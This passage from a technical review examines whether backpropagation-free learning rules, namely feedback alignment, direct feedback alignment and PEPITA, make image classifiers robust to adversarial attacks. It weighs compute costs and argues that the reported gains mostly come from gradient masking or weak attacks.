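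Some methods are less reliable than their averages suggest. One-step training with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs on CIFAR-10. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3, about what we would expect if one run in three had collapsed. NuAT, among the best on CIFAR-10, did worse than plain FGSM training on Tiny-ImageNet. Having to train twice or watch for a collapse offsets part of the saving.

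Other recent methods keep the multi-step attack but use it less often. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) attacks only the fraction ρ of each batch that seems most informative, and gives the reduction in computation as a factor of about 1/ρ. This is somewhat overstated, because the ordinary training pass remains. For example, attacking a fifth of the images with ten steps lowers the forward-pass count from 23 to 7 per image, a factor of 3.3 rather than 5.

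The measured time saving is smaller than the fraction suggests. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a selection ratio of 20% cut training time on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, by 56.5%, from 36.63 to 15.95 minutes. On Tiny-ImageNet it cut training time by 50.5%. Robust accuracy on both datasets was higher than with full PGD training. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with ordinary training and switches to adversarial training later, which saves 8% to 25%.

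### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Papers usually report the robust model's clean accuracy but not that of a comparable ordinary model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. For about half the models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points and the other two hardly change.

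These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models had a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, still 5.85 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model of any design. The comparison by architecture probably understates the loss for some of the newest models, because they were trained on millions of synthetic images that were not used to train the ordinary networks.

Within one method, a designer can usually trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, or the reverse. In free training on CIFAR-10, two repeats per batch gave 91.45% clean accuracy and 33.92% under PGD, while ten repeats gave 83.94% and 46.31%. Some newer methods try to improve both. *Generalist++* (2025) made a real but small improvement on ImageNet, raising a 50-layer network's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 points. The transformer experiments of Wu and colleagues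 show that more data has helped much more. Their best model has 95.76% clean accuracy, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, though that network is smaller and had far less data.

This trade-off can make other methods look better than they are. A new rule may produce a network with lower clean accuracy and somewhat higher robust accuracy than ordinary backpropagation. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget or few repeats can do the same, so the new rule has an advantage only if it gains more robust accuracy for the same drop in clean accuracy.

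### The accounting for any alternative

The total compute a defence requires is the compute per update, times the number of updates, times the number of training runs, plus any compute it adds to each later prediction. Claims that a learning rule saves compute often consider only the compute per update. A rule that halves the compute per update but needs four times as many updates doubles the training compute.

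The number of runs includes those used to search for hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Twenty trial runs of ordinary training, at 3 forward passes per image each, take 60 passes per image, more than twice the 27 that a single run of ten-step adversarial training takes. A new learning rule and adversarial training both need tuning, but only adversarial training already has published settings that work on the common benchmarks.

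Extra computation at inference matters because it recurs with every prediction. Ten-step TRADES training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs uses about 120 million more forward passes than ordinary training. A network that avoids this extra training but takes twice as long to classify each image will have used up the saved computation after about 120 million predictions. A small research model may never make that many, but a busy online service could make them in days.

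The compute used by adversarial training should be weighed against the clean accuracy and the robust accuracy it achieves, with the latter measured at a stated ε under attacks suited to the network. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, free training reaches about 41% under AutoAttack with nearly the same compute as ordinary training, and one-step training reaches about 43% with less than twice the compute. To improve on free training, a biologically inspired rule that adds no compute to backpropagation would have to exceed roughly 41% robust accuracy, with clean accuracy around 86%.

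## Feedback alignment: random feedback weights that mislead the attack

Feedback alignment is the simplest way to remove weight transport from backpropagation. The error still travels backwards from the output, but through fixed random weights instead of the transposed forward weights. A training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, so any robustness from the rule would add almost no computation. Two early studies reported that networks trained this way hardly lose accuracy under gradient attacks. However, the attacks in those studies also used the random weights to compute their gradients.

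### The update rules

Take a network with two hidden layers, h₁ = φ(a₁) and h₂ = φ(a₂), where a₁ = W₁x and a₂ = W₂h₁. A third matrix, W₃, turns h₂ into class scores, and the output error is again e = p − y. Backpropagation, feedback alignment (FA) and direct feedback alignment (DFA) all change the weights by the same formulas:

ΔW₃ = −η · e h₂ᵀ,  ΔW₂ = −η · δ₂h₁ᵀ,  ΔW₁ = −η · δ₁xᵀ

They differ only in how they compute the hidden error signals δ₂ and δ₁.

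| Rule | δ₂ | δ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (W₃ᵀe) ⊙ φ′(a₂) | (W₂ᵀδ₂) ⊙ φ′(a₁) |
| FA | (B₂e) ⊙ φ′(a₂) | (B₁δ₂) ⊙ φ′(a₁) |
| DFA | (B₂e) ⊙ φ′(a₂) | (B₁e) ⊙ φ′(a₁) |

The entries of B₁ and B₂ are random and stay fixed throughout training. *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (Lillicrap, Cownden et al., 2014) introduced FA, and *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Nøkland, 2016) introduced DFA. FA still passes the error from layer to layer, while DFA sends it straight from the output to every hidden layer, so that no layer has to wait for the one above it. Both rules remove the weight transport objection to backpropagation, but they still use signed errors and the slope φ′, so some other objections remain.

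### Why learning with random feedback works

It is not obvious that either rule should work. In the earlier example, the hidden neuron's correct share of the blame was 0.55 for output errors of 0.5 and −0.5. If its random feedback weights are 0.2 and 0.6, it instead receives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.2. This has the wrong sign, so the rule changes the neuron's incoming weights in the wrong direction. Early in training, this happens about half the time.

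Learning succeeds because the forward weights adapt to the feedback weights. In a linear network with one hidden layer, where W₂ again leads to the output, Lillicrap and colleagues show that the feedback is useful as long as, on average,

eᵀW₂Be > 0

The signal Be therefore lies within 90° of backpropagation's signal, W₂ᵀe. A small enough step within 90° of the direction of steepest descent still lowers the loss. During training, the measured angle began at about 90°, where the feedback gives no useful direction, and soon shrank. B is fixed, so only a change in the forward weights can have reduced the angle.

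A network with one neuron per layer shows how this happens. Its output is W₂W₁x. Let x = 1, the target 1, the feedback weight B = 1, and both forward weights 0 at the start. The output is 0 and the error e is −1, so the first update raises W₁ by η. W₂ stays at 0 because the hidden activity h was 0. At the next step h is positive, so the update −η · e · h raises W₂ too. If B is −1 instead, W₁, h and W₂ become negative in turn. In both cases W₂ takes the sign of B, after which the feedback pushes W₁ in the right direction. Lillicrap and colleagues found a small region of starting weights from which this fails, but starting near zero avoids it.

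The same thing happens with matrices. Each update to W₁ adds a component along −Be to the hidden activity for that image. The output rule, −η · e hᵀ, then adds a multiple of e eᵀBᵀ to W₂. Over many images, these additions push W₂ towards Bᵀ. This argument holds only if the error on each image keeps roughly the same direction during training. Nøkland makes that assumption in a theorem that extends the idea to deeper networks, and notes that the sign of each error stays constant when the targets are 0 and 1.

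Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2020), in *Align, then memorise*, found two phases in the training of shallow networks with DFA. First the forward weights align with the feedback weights, and then they move partly out of alignment to fit the data better. The theory is still incomplete. Chu and Bacho (2023), in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, show that strong alignment can coexist with poor performance. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (2021) cites a proof that very large networks can reach zero training error even if their forward and feedback weights do not align.

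Refinetti and colleagues trained four-layer networks several times from different starting weights. Under backpropagation, the final weights of two runs were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction. Under DFA with the same feedback matrices in each run, the similarity was between 0.5 and 1. DFA therefore favors particular solutions among the many that fit the training data, and a learning rule could affect robustness in this way without a change of objective. But the random matrices determine which solutions DFA favors, and they have no connection with adversarial perturbations, so there is no obvious reason for those solutions to be more robust than others.

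### Accuracy on clean images

On MNIST, random feedback reduces accuracy little or not at all. Lillicrap and colleagues found that a network with 1,000 hidden neurons made 2.1% errors with FA and 2.4% with backpropagation. On harder images, accuracy drops much more. In *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021) released BioTorch, a software library for such rules, and used it to train ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. With the Adam optimiser, the error on clean test images was 10.0% for backpropagation, 29.6% for FA and 32.2% for DFA. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the errors were 8.6%, 32.2% and 45.9%.

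DFA still had this problem in 2026. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and measured 92.2% accuracy with backpropagation. DFA reached 72.7% when they divided the network into four modules and used backpropagation inside each, and 60.6% with 16 modules. They attribute the gap to DFA's fixed matrix, which cannot represent the nonlinear layers between a hidden layer and the output. Their variant replaces the matrix with a small trained network and reaches 85.4% with four modules and 81.5% with 16.

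DFA could be faster than backpropagation on suitable hardware. Lin and colleagues estimate that its backward pass on ResNet-32 would take 0.24 milliseconds, compared with 3.45 milliseconds for backpropagation. The DFA estimate counts only the slowest layer because it assumes all layers update at once.

In some networks, random feedback may not train the deeper layers usefully. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (Hao, Wan and Zhai, 2026) tested fully connected residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation reached 60.7% accuracy, FA 34.5% and DFA 29.7%. When only the first and last parts of the network were trained and the blocks kept their random starting weights, accuracy was 34.9%.

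These losses matter because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The FA-trained ResNet-20 classifies about 70% of clean images correctly. Free adversarial training takes about as long as ordinary training and produces a network that classifies about 86% correctly and is measurably robust.

### A misdirected attack

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and computes f = x₁ − x₂. It answers "A" when f is positive and "B" when f is negative. For the input (0.6, 0.5), f is 0.1 and the answer is "A". An attacker with ε = 0.1 wants to lower f. The true gradient of f is (1, −1), so FGSM lowers the first input and raises the second. The result is (0.5, 0.6), where f is −0.1 and the answer is "B".

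Now suppose the attacker replaces the true gradient with random feedback weights, (1, 0.5). Both are positive, so the attack lowers both inputs and produces (0.5, 0.4). The two changes cancel, f is still 0.1, and the answer is still "A". The network hasn't changed and the adversarial example (0.5, 0.6) still exists, but this second attack moves in the wrong direction.

More inputs make the misdirected attack even weaker relative to the correct one. On a CIFAR-10 image, random feedback would give the wrong sign for about half of the 3,072 values. If all the true weights had the same size, the attack would typically change a neuron's weighted sum by only 1/√3072 (less than 2%) as much as the correct signs would, and so do no more damage than random noise.

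A trained FA network's feedback is not completely random, because the forward weights have partly aligned with it. But this alignment does not extend to the pixels, because training needs an error signal only as far down as the first hidden layer. An attacker who follows the FA rule to the input needs another random matrix for the last step, and training does not align W₁ with that matrix. The last step therefore scrambles any useful information in the hidden error signals.

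### Attacks through the feedback weights

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport* (Akrout, 2019) reported the first such tests. Akrout trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with backpropagation and with FA, and attacked each network using the gradients from its own rule. The attacks were FGSM and two ten-step methods, one equivalent to PGD without a random start and one with momentum. On MNIST, the backpropagation network's accuracy fell to zero as ε increased, while the FA network's accuracy stayed at about 97% for every ε from 0 to 1. Akrout concluded that FA provides "actual robustness".

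The 97% accuracy at ε = 1 shows that something is wrong with the attack, because an attacker with that budget can replace any digit with any other. Even random changes of that size should do serious damage. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a full step overwrites every pixel with a nonzero gradient, erasing the original digit. The attack may therefore have left many images almost unchanged, perhaps because the computed gradients were zero, as in the saturated networks that Brendel and Bethge examined.

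Akrout's transfer test contradicts the claim of robustness. Adversarial examples made on the backpropagation network fooled the FA network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker without the FA network's weights therefore did better than one who had them, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, even the misdirected attack reduced the FA network's accuracy, though more slowly than backpropagation's. Akrout varied ε in steps of 0.1, so the smallest perturbation was more than three times the usual 8/255. Akrout ends by calling for more exhaustive tests on harder datasets.

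Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout ran a larger study two years later with the ResNet-20 networks described above. They used FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD that averages several gradient estimates, and the version used in TRADES training, and raised ε from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. The accuracy of the FA and DFA networks barely fell under any of the four attacks. Networks whose feedback weights kept the signs of the forward weights lost accuracy, as did those trained with backpropagation. We would expect this from the two-input example, since FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient.

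They also ran two attacks that need no gradients, on 500 test images. One was Square Attack, a part of AutoAttack that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that increase the loss. The FA and DFA networks had seemed almost immune to an attacker with full access, but they were vulnerable to this attack, which uses only their outputs, and had no advantage over networks trained with backpropagation. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout had suggested that noisy gradients might weaken the white-box attacks, and this result supports that explanation.

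The other attack changes one to five pixels by any amount, and the FA network did resist it better than the backpropagation network. This attack does not use gradients, so misdirected gradients cannot explain the result, and it may be a real effect of the learning rule. But the sample is small, the attack is very different from one that changes every pixel slightly, and the networks differed by almost 20 points in clean accuracy. A backpropagation network with about 70% clean accuracy would have been a better comparison.

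### The correct gradient restores the attack

The obvious remedy is to keep the trained network and replace the backward pass. Lin and Sengupta (2025) did this systematically in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*. In what they call a hybrid attack, they copied the trained network's weights into a second network with the same structure, computed the second network's gradients by backpropagation, and used those gradients to attack the first.

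Most of Lin and Sengupta's experiments used spiking networks, in which neurons communicate by brief all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps. They compared backpropagation, FA, DFA and a fourth rule, local error, which gives each layer its own loss through a fixed random matrix. They trained the spiking networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and DVS Gesture, a set of hand gestures from 29 people filmed with a camera that records changes in brightness instead of full frames. They also tested non-spiking networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All the image classifiers were versions of LeNet-5, which is small enough for the local rules to train reasonably well. On CIFAR-10, the non-spiking network's clean accuracy was 74.4% with backpropagation, 71.1% with FA, 68.3% with DFA and 64.6% with local error.

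First, they attacked a backpropagation network with FGSM while replacing the transposed matrices in the backward pass with random ones, layer by layer. The attack became weaker with each replacement, up to the fourth. The network itself did not change, so the random matrices alone account for the apparent gain in robustness.

They then used FGSM to attack the networks trained by the other rules, with budgets of 16/255 to 96/255 on MNIST, 8/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 to 128/255 on DVS Gesture. When the attack used each rule's own feedback, the FA, DFA and local-error networks looked more robust than the backpropagation networks, especially on CIFAR-10. The hybrid attack did more damage on all three datasets. It was also stronger with PGD, in ordinary networks, and in a black-box test where the attacker knew the architecture but had to train a substitute. Lin and Sengupta conclude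 that the apparent resilience is "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation".

In an ordinary network, the hybrid attack is a correctly computed white-box attack, because the copy has the same weights and outputs as the target and therefore exactly the same gradient. This makes FA an unusual case of masking. The true gradient of an FA network can be usable, unlike in Nayebi and Ganguli's saturated networks, but an attack that goes through the random feedback weights calculates something else. In spiking networks, the hybrid attack's gradient is less exact, because a pulse has no useful derivative and the attacker has to substitute a smooth approximation. Lin and Sengupta found spiking networks more resistant to the hybrid attack than ordinary ones. They attribute this to the discrete pulses, but the inexact gradient could also contribute.

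Their PGD attack was weak. It took only three steps of 0.07. The largest CIFAR-10 budget was 16/255, or about 0.063, so a single step could move a pixel to the edge of the budget, leaving little room for gradual adjustment. On MNIST the steps were too small, because three of them from the clean image can change a pixel by at most 0.21, while the largest budget was about 0.38. The earlier claims still fail, because a stronger attack could only lower the measured robustness further, but these tests don't give a reliable robust accuracy. The word "largely" leaves room for a small real difference between the rules, and measuring it would take something like AutoAttack with correct gradients.

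In some networks, even attacks that use the correct gradient may fail. When Hao and colleagues trained one residual network with DFA, the true gradient at its deepest layer shrank from about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ during training. The local loss favoured ever larger block outputs, which made the final normalisation layer scale the gradient down. They did not test attacks. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so shrinkage alone would not stop it, but rounding errors could make those signs wrong. A careful test of such a network would therefore also include a gradient-free attack.

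Lin and Sengupta also point out that a network that generates its training attacks through random feedback learns to withstand only weak attacks. Effective adversarial training needs correct gradients, and computing them requires the weight transport that FA was meant to avoid.

### Secret weights and optical hardware

Hiding the feedback weights does not stop an attacker from computing the gradient with respect to the input, because that gradient depends only on the forward pass. *Hardware Beyond Backpropagation* (2020) describes an optical device that performs DFA's feedback step by scattering light, so the random matrix exists only as a physical object, but an attacker does not need that matrix. A defender who argues that real attackers rarely have a network's weights would therefore have to rely on hiding the forward weights.

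Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, hid part of the forward pass instead. They replaced one fully connected layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network, with an optical processor. The processor takes a vector x of zeros and ones, multiplies it by a random matrix U by scattering light through a material, and measures the intensity |Ux|². Even the designers do not know the entries of U, so they cannot backpropagate through the device. They used DFA to send an error signal around it to the layer below, and trained the rest of the network by backpropagation.

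They attacked this network with 50 steps of PGD, using either the same DFA signal or another random matrix in place of U. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its accuracy under attack was 20 to 40 points higher than that of an ordinary VGG-16 attacked with exact gradients. Because the attacker had full knowledge only of the ordinary VGG-16, the difference reflects the information hidden from the attacker as well as any robustness.

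Attacks that use only the network's outputs are more informative. With ε = 8/256 and up to 15,000 queries per image, the strongest of three such attacks fooled the ordinary network on every image it had classified correctly, and a network with a simulated optical layer on 70% of such images for CIFAR-10 and 76% for CIFAR-100. When Cappelli and colleagues tested the components separately, the gain came from the random projection and the conversion to zeros and ones. DFA alone did not help against attacks that estimate gradients from the outputs. They did not find this surprising, since they regard DFA as a noisier approximation of backpropagation that has little effect on the final network's robustness to such attacks.

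DFA did help against transfer attacks. A VGG-16 trained with the hybrid method, without an optical layer, resisted adversarial examples made on a backpropagation-trained VGG-16 better than a second backpropagation-trained VGG-16 did. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that DFA leads to different features, which fits the finding that DFA favours particular solutions. But the result does not show that these features are more robust. Attacks transfer best between similar networks, and the second backpropagation-trained network shared both its architecture and its learning rule with the source. A fairer test would also have used a DFA-trained network as the source.

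U is also not permanently secret, because an attacker with access to the device can estimate it from the device's responses. For a matrix of about 10,000 by 100,000 entries, Cappelli and colleagues report that this takes 72 minutes with a relative error of 32%, or 19 hours with a relative error of 8%. The device in their white-box tests used a much smaller matrix, 512 by 8,000. If the scaling they give holds at that size, an attacker could recover the matrix with 8% error in about three minutes. A defender can use a larger matrix, or periodically replace U and retrain the classifier.

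In a later paper, *ROPUST*, the same group (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021) write that hidden parameters alone are less effective than adversarial training. They therefore attached the optical layer to nine models that were already robust and trained only the new classifier, which took about ten minutes on one GPU. Accuracy improved under all four AutoAttack methods, which were adapted to work around the hidden matrix. But in simulations where the attacker knew part of U, accuracy dropped sharply once that knowledge passed a threshold, which the recovery methods of the time did not reach. The gain under Square Attack did not come from the defence, since retraining an ordinary classifier layer on clean images produced the same gain.

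*On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) summarises tests on another kind of analog chip, with similar results. In these tests, networks on the chip resisted attackers who did not know about the hardware, but lost much of that advantage when attackers could use the chip itself to prepare their examples.

Secrecy can still be useful because it makes attacks harder. But it leaves the adversarial examples in place, and anyone who obtains the weights, copies the device or makes enough queries can find them. An adversarially trained network keeps its robustness even after its owner publishes the weights. Secrecy also does not depend on the learning rule, since the owner of a network trained with backpropagation can just as easily keep its weights on a private server.

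## PEPITA: learning from a second forward pass

Early claims that feedback alignment makes networks robust failed because the attacks used the random feedback weights instead of the true forward weights. PEPITA, a later rule, has a stronger claim to robustness because its networks seemed to withstand attacks that used the forward weights. Dellaferrera and Kreiman (2022) introduced the rule in *Error-driven Input Modulation*. Its name stands for "Present the Error to Perturb the Input To modulate Activity".

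PEPITA has no backward pass. The network processes each training image twice, the second time with a slight change to the image that depends on the network's error on the first pass. Each hidden weight then changes according to how much the activity differed between the two passes.

### One update in numbers

The first pass through a network with one hidden layer is an ordinary one. The input x gives the hidden activities h = φ(W₁x) and the class probabilities p, and the error is e = p − y. A fixed random matrix F turns this error, which has one entry per class, into a pattern with one entry per pixel value. The program adds the pattern to the image and runs the network again with the same weights:

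ĥ = φ(W₁(x + Fe))

The weights then change by

ΔW₁ = −η · (h − ĥ)(x + Fe)ᵀ  and  ΔW₂ = −η · e ĥᵀ

The output rule is almost the same as backpropagation's, because the error is directly available at the output. In a deeper network, every hidden layer uses the difference between its activities in the two forward passes. F is small, so with the scaling that Dellaferrera and Kreiman chose for MNIST, Fe typically changes a pixel by about 0.01.

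In the earlier backpropagation example, the hidden neuron feeds two output neurons through weights of 0.8 and −0.3, and the output errors are 0.5 and −0.5. If the hidden neuron receives two inputs, x = (1, 0.5), through weights of 0.4 and 0.2, its activity in the first pass is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the rows of F are (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), then Fe is (−0.1, 0.1), and the modified input, x + Fe, is (0.9, 0.6). The activity in the second pass is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the difference, h − ĥ, is 0.02.

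With a learning rate of 0.5, the first weight falls by 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.009 and the second by 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.006. This lowers the neuron's activity on the original input from 0.5 to 0.488. Backpropagation would also have lowered it, since the neuron's share of the error was positive. But if every sign in F had been flipped, the second pass would have given 0.52, and the rule would have wrongly raised the activity.

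A PEPITA iteration takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because it runs the network forward twice and computing the weight changes takes roughly as much as one more pass. Ordinary backpropagation takes the same amount, so any robustness from the rule itself would again require almost no extra computation.

### Why the rule learns

As in feedback alignment, the forward weights adapt to the random matrix, F. Dellaferrera and Kreiman found that the angle between F and the product of the forward weight matrices rose from about 90° to about 120° during training on MNIST. The rule requires an angle above 90° because it adds Fe to the image instead of subtracting it. To check that the error in the second pass matters, they replaced it with random noise or set F to zero so that only the output layer learned. In both cases, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was much lower but still above chance.

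Srinivasan, Mignacco and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback*, made the relation to feedback alignment exact enough to calculate with. Because Fe is small, the difference in activity is approximately

h − ĥ ≈ −(W₁Fe) ⊙ φ′(W₁x)

This is the feedback alignment rule with −W₁F in place of the random matrix B. In the example, −W₁F is (0.02, −0.02), which has the same signs as the forward weights 0.8 and −0.3, so the update was in the right direction. Unlike B, −W₁F changes as training updates W₁. On MNIST, the accuracy of networks trained with the approximate rule closely followed that of PEPITA networks.

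This similarity is a reason to be cautious about PEPITA's robustness. Lin and Sengupta found that networks trained with feedback alignment lost most of their apparent resilience once the attack used the correct gradient. If PEPITA networks stay robust under such an attack, the cause must be something that feedback alignment lacks.

PEPITA removes weight transport and the separate backward phase, but it still has biological problems. A neuron has to remember its activity from the first pass until the second. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the update as the difference between two Hebbian terms, each a product of the activities on the two sides of a connection. The network can then apply one term during each pass, but its accuracy on MNIST drops from about 98% to 92.78%. In *Forward Target Propagation*, As-Saquib, Abeer and colleagues (2025) object that early sensory neurons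 do not receive information about task errors. Dellaferrera and Kreiman acknowledge that no such signal reaches the retina, and suggest that in deeper networks the error could enter at a low hidden layer instead of the input.

On unaltered images, PEPITA is about as accurate as feedback alignment. Dellaferrera and Kreiman measured the following accuracies, in percent. The convolutional networks had one convolutional layer.

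| Rule | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional | CIFAR-100, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.63 | 55.27 | 64.99 | 34.20 |
| Feedback alignment | 98.42 | 53.82 | 57.51 | 27.15 |
| PEPITA | 98.01 | 52.57 | 56.33 | 27.56 |

### The hypothesis of a shared error signal

The claim of robustness comes from Farinha, Ortner and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Robustness*. They postulate that gradient attacks do more damage to networks trained with backpropagation because both the attacks and backpropagation use the hidden error signal δ. PEPITA never computes δ, so its networks might be less vulnerable to them.

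The attack and backpropagation both use δ, which makes the attack easy to compute with the tools of backpropagation. This does not explain why the network should be sensitive to the attack, and an attacker can compute δ just as well for a PEPITA network. Training on δ also reduces the error on the training images, and δ shrinks with that error.

Only measurements can show whether PEPITA's weights are less sensitive. Farinha and colleagues tested the networks fairly by attacking each one through its true forward weights, which Akrout had not done in 2019. They point out that an attack through F would be too weak to be informative.

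### Robustness that depends on the learning rate

Each network had one hidden layer of 1,024 rectified linear units and a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities. Farinha and colleagues trained the networks with a squared-error loss for up to 100 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They tried 50 learning rates for each rule, chose the best on validation images, and averaged test results over five random starts. The PGD attack took 40 steps of size 0.1 with ε = 0.3 on every dataset.

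The results depended on how the "best" learning rate was defined. One set of experiments used the rate that gave the highest clean accuracy, and another used the rate that gave the highest accuracy under PGD. None of these networks trained on adversarial examples. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD, in per cent.

| Rule and selection | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
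|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, selected on clean images | 98.58 / 2.50 | 90.52 / 1.96 | 57.05 / 0.00 | 27.54 / 0.00 |
| PEPITA, selected on clean images | 98.16 / 0.06 | 86.46 / 0.00 | 52.15 / 0.00 | 25.88 / 0.00 |
| Backpropagation, selected under PGD | 94.22 / 92.72 | 44 / 23 | 10.00 / 9.98 | 9.08 / 0.33 |
| PEPITA, selected under PGD | 97.69 / 97.56 | 80.65 / 80.48 | 41.82 / 41.73 | 17.10 / 16.76 |

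The second row shows most directly that the learning rule alone does not provide robustness. With the learning rate one would normally choose, PEPITA networks had essentially no robust accuracy on any of the four datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they did slightly worse than the backpropagation networks.

The claim of "intrinsic" robustness is based on the last row. PEPITA networks selected under PGD lost almost no accuracy to the attack, although on CIFAR-10 their clean accuracy was about ten points lower than that of those selected on clean images. Backpropagation networks selected the same way did badly on every dataset except MNIST. Farinha and colleagues report that the search tended to select much larger learning rates for backpropagation, at which training either did not converge or never got started. Its 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is what a network scores if it gives every image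 the same label, and such a network is also perfectly robust because no perturbation changes its answer.

The robustness in the last row came from selection under PGD, which uses adversarial examples to build the network even though training does not. This selection also takes more computation than a single run of adversarial training. Fifty trial runs at three forward passes per image come to 150 passes, before counting the attacks on the validation images, while one run of adversarial training with 40 PGD steps takes fewer than 90. Farinha and colleagues searched equally hard for all their networks, so the comparison between rules is fair in this respect.

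### Training on adversarial examples

The best-known figures from this work are average accuracy losses under PGD of 0.26 points for PEPITA and 8.05 points for backpropagation. Farinha and colleagues measured them on MNIST networks trained on PGD examples, so the figures do not describe intrinsic robustness. The researchers chose 13 levels of clean accuracy between 96% and 99%, took the most robust network of each kind near each level, and averaged the drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under PGD. The abstract of the first version, *Efficient Biologically Plausible Adversarial Training*, gives both figures without the restriction to MNIST, which the latest abstract includes.

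The table below shows how the adversarially trained networks performed on all four datasets, with learning rates selected on clean images. Rows for PGD training list accuracy on clean images and under PGD, and rows for FGSM training list accuracy on clean images, under FGSM and under PGD.

| Rule and training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, PGD training | 98.73 / 89.93 | 85.16 / 67.42 | 35.83 / 8.58 | 12.45 / 2.11 |
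| PEPITA, PGD training | 98.18 / 97.30 | 83.73 / 83.19 | 45.12 / 44.94 | 22.30 / 2.9 |
| Backpropagation, FGSM training | 98.93 / 91.04 / 86.25 | 84.90 / 66.31 / 57.95 | 51.56 / 45.06 / 0.05 | 26.59 / 2.51 / 1.19 |
| PEPITA, FGSM training | 98.00 / 97.91 / 97.81 | 80.70 / 80.68 / 80.27 | 41.22 / 41.22 / 41.00 | 17.89 / 17.68 / 17.53 |

Farinha and colleagues conclude that PEPITA gains more from adversarial training and that one-step training is enough for it. This would be useful if it held up, but generating effective training attacks would bring back weight transport, as with feedback alignment.

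They also state that neither rule suffered catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under PGD did not drop to zero. But on CIFAR-10, their backpropagation model had 45.06% accuracy under FGSM and 0.05% under PGD, which is a clear case of catastrophic overfitting. The CIFAR-10 comparison is therefore between PEPITA and a failed training run. Methods that prevent this failure with little extra computation already existed, and a fair test would have included one.

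### Signs that the attack failed

A budget of 0.3 is common on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it is almost ten times the usual 8/255. It lets an attacker turn any image whose pixel values lie between 0.2 and 0.8 into uniform grey. Yet PGD made the PEPITA network misclassify only about 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. The best adversarially trained networks lose about a fifth of their accuracy at 8/255. A network with one hidden layer and 42% clean accuracy is very unlikely to resist a far larger perturbation almost completely.

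The results for backpropagation on MNIST are just as odd. An ordinary backpropagation network, tuned only by a search over learning rates, kept 92.72% accuracy under PGD, while one trained on PGD examples kept 89.93%. If the first number were real, adversarial training on MNIST would be pointless. The cause cannot be specific to PEPITA, since the same thing happens with backpropagation.

Small changes in the learning rate had very large effects. On MNIST, PEPITA's accuracy under PGD was 0.06% with a learning rate of 0.255 and 97.56% with 0.378, which is outside the stated search range of 0.001 to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from zero to 41.73% when the learning rate went from 0.012 to 0.025. Real robustness would more plausibly change gradually, so jumps this large look more like the effect of a threshold in the attack's arithmetic.

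The CIFAR-100 results also call for caution. PEPITA networks had 16.76% accuracy under PGD without adversarial training, 17.53% after training on FGSM examples, and only 2.9% after training on PGD examples. Training on the attack used in the test should help more than training on a weaker one. The learning rate may be part of the reason it didn't, since the PGD-trained networks had the lowest rate, 0.021, compared with 0.041 and 0.061 for the other two. On the other datasets, the learning rate explains the results less well. On CIFAR-10, PEPITA networks trained at the same rate of 0.012 had no robust accuracy after ordinary training and 44.94% after PGD training.

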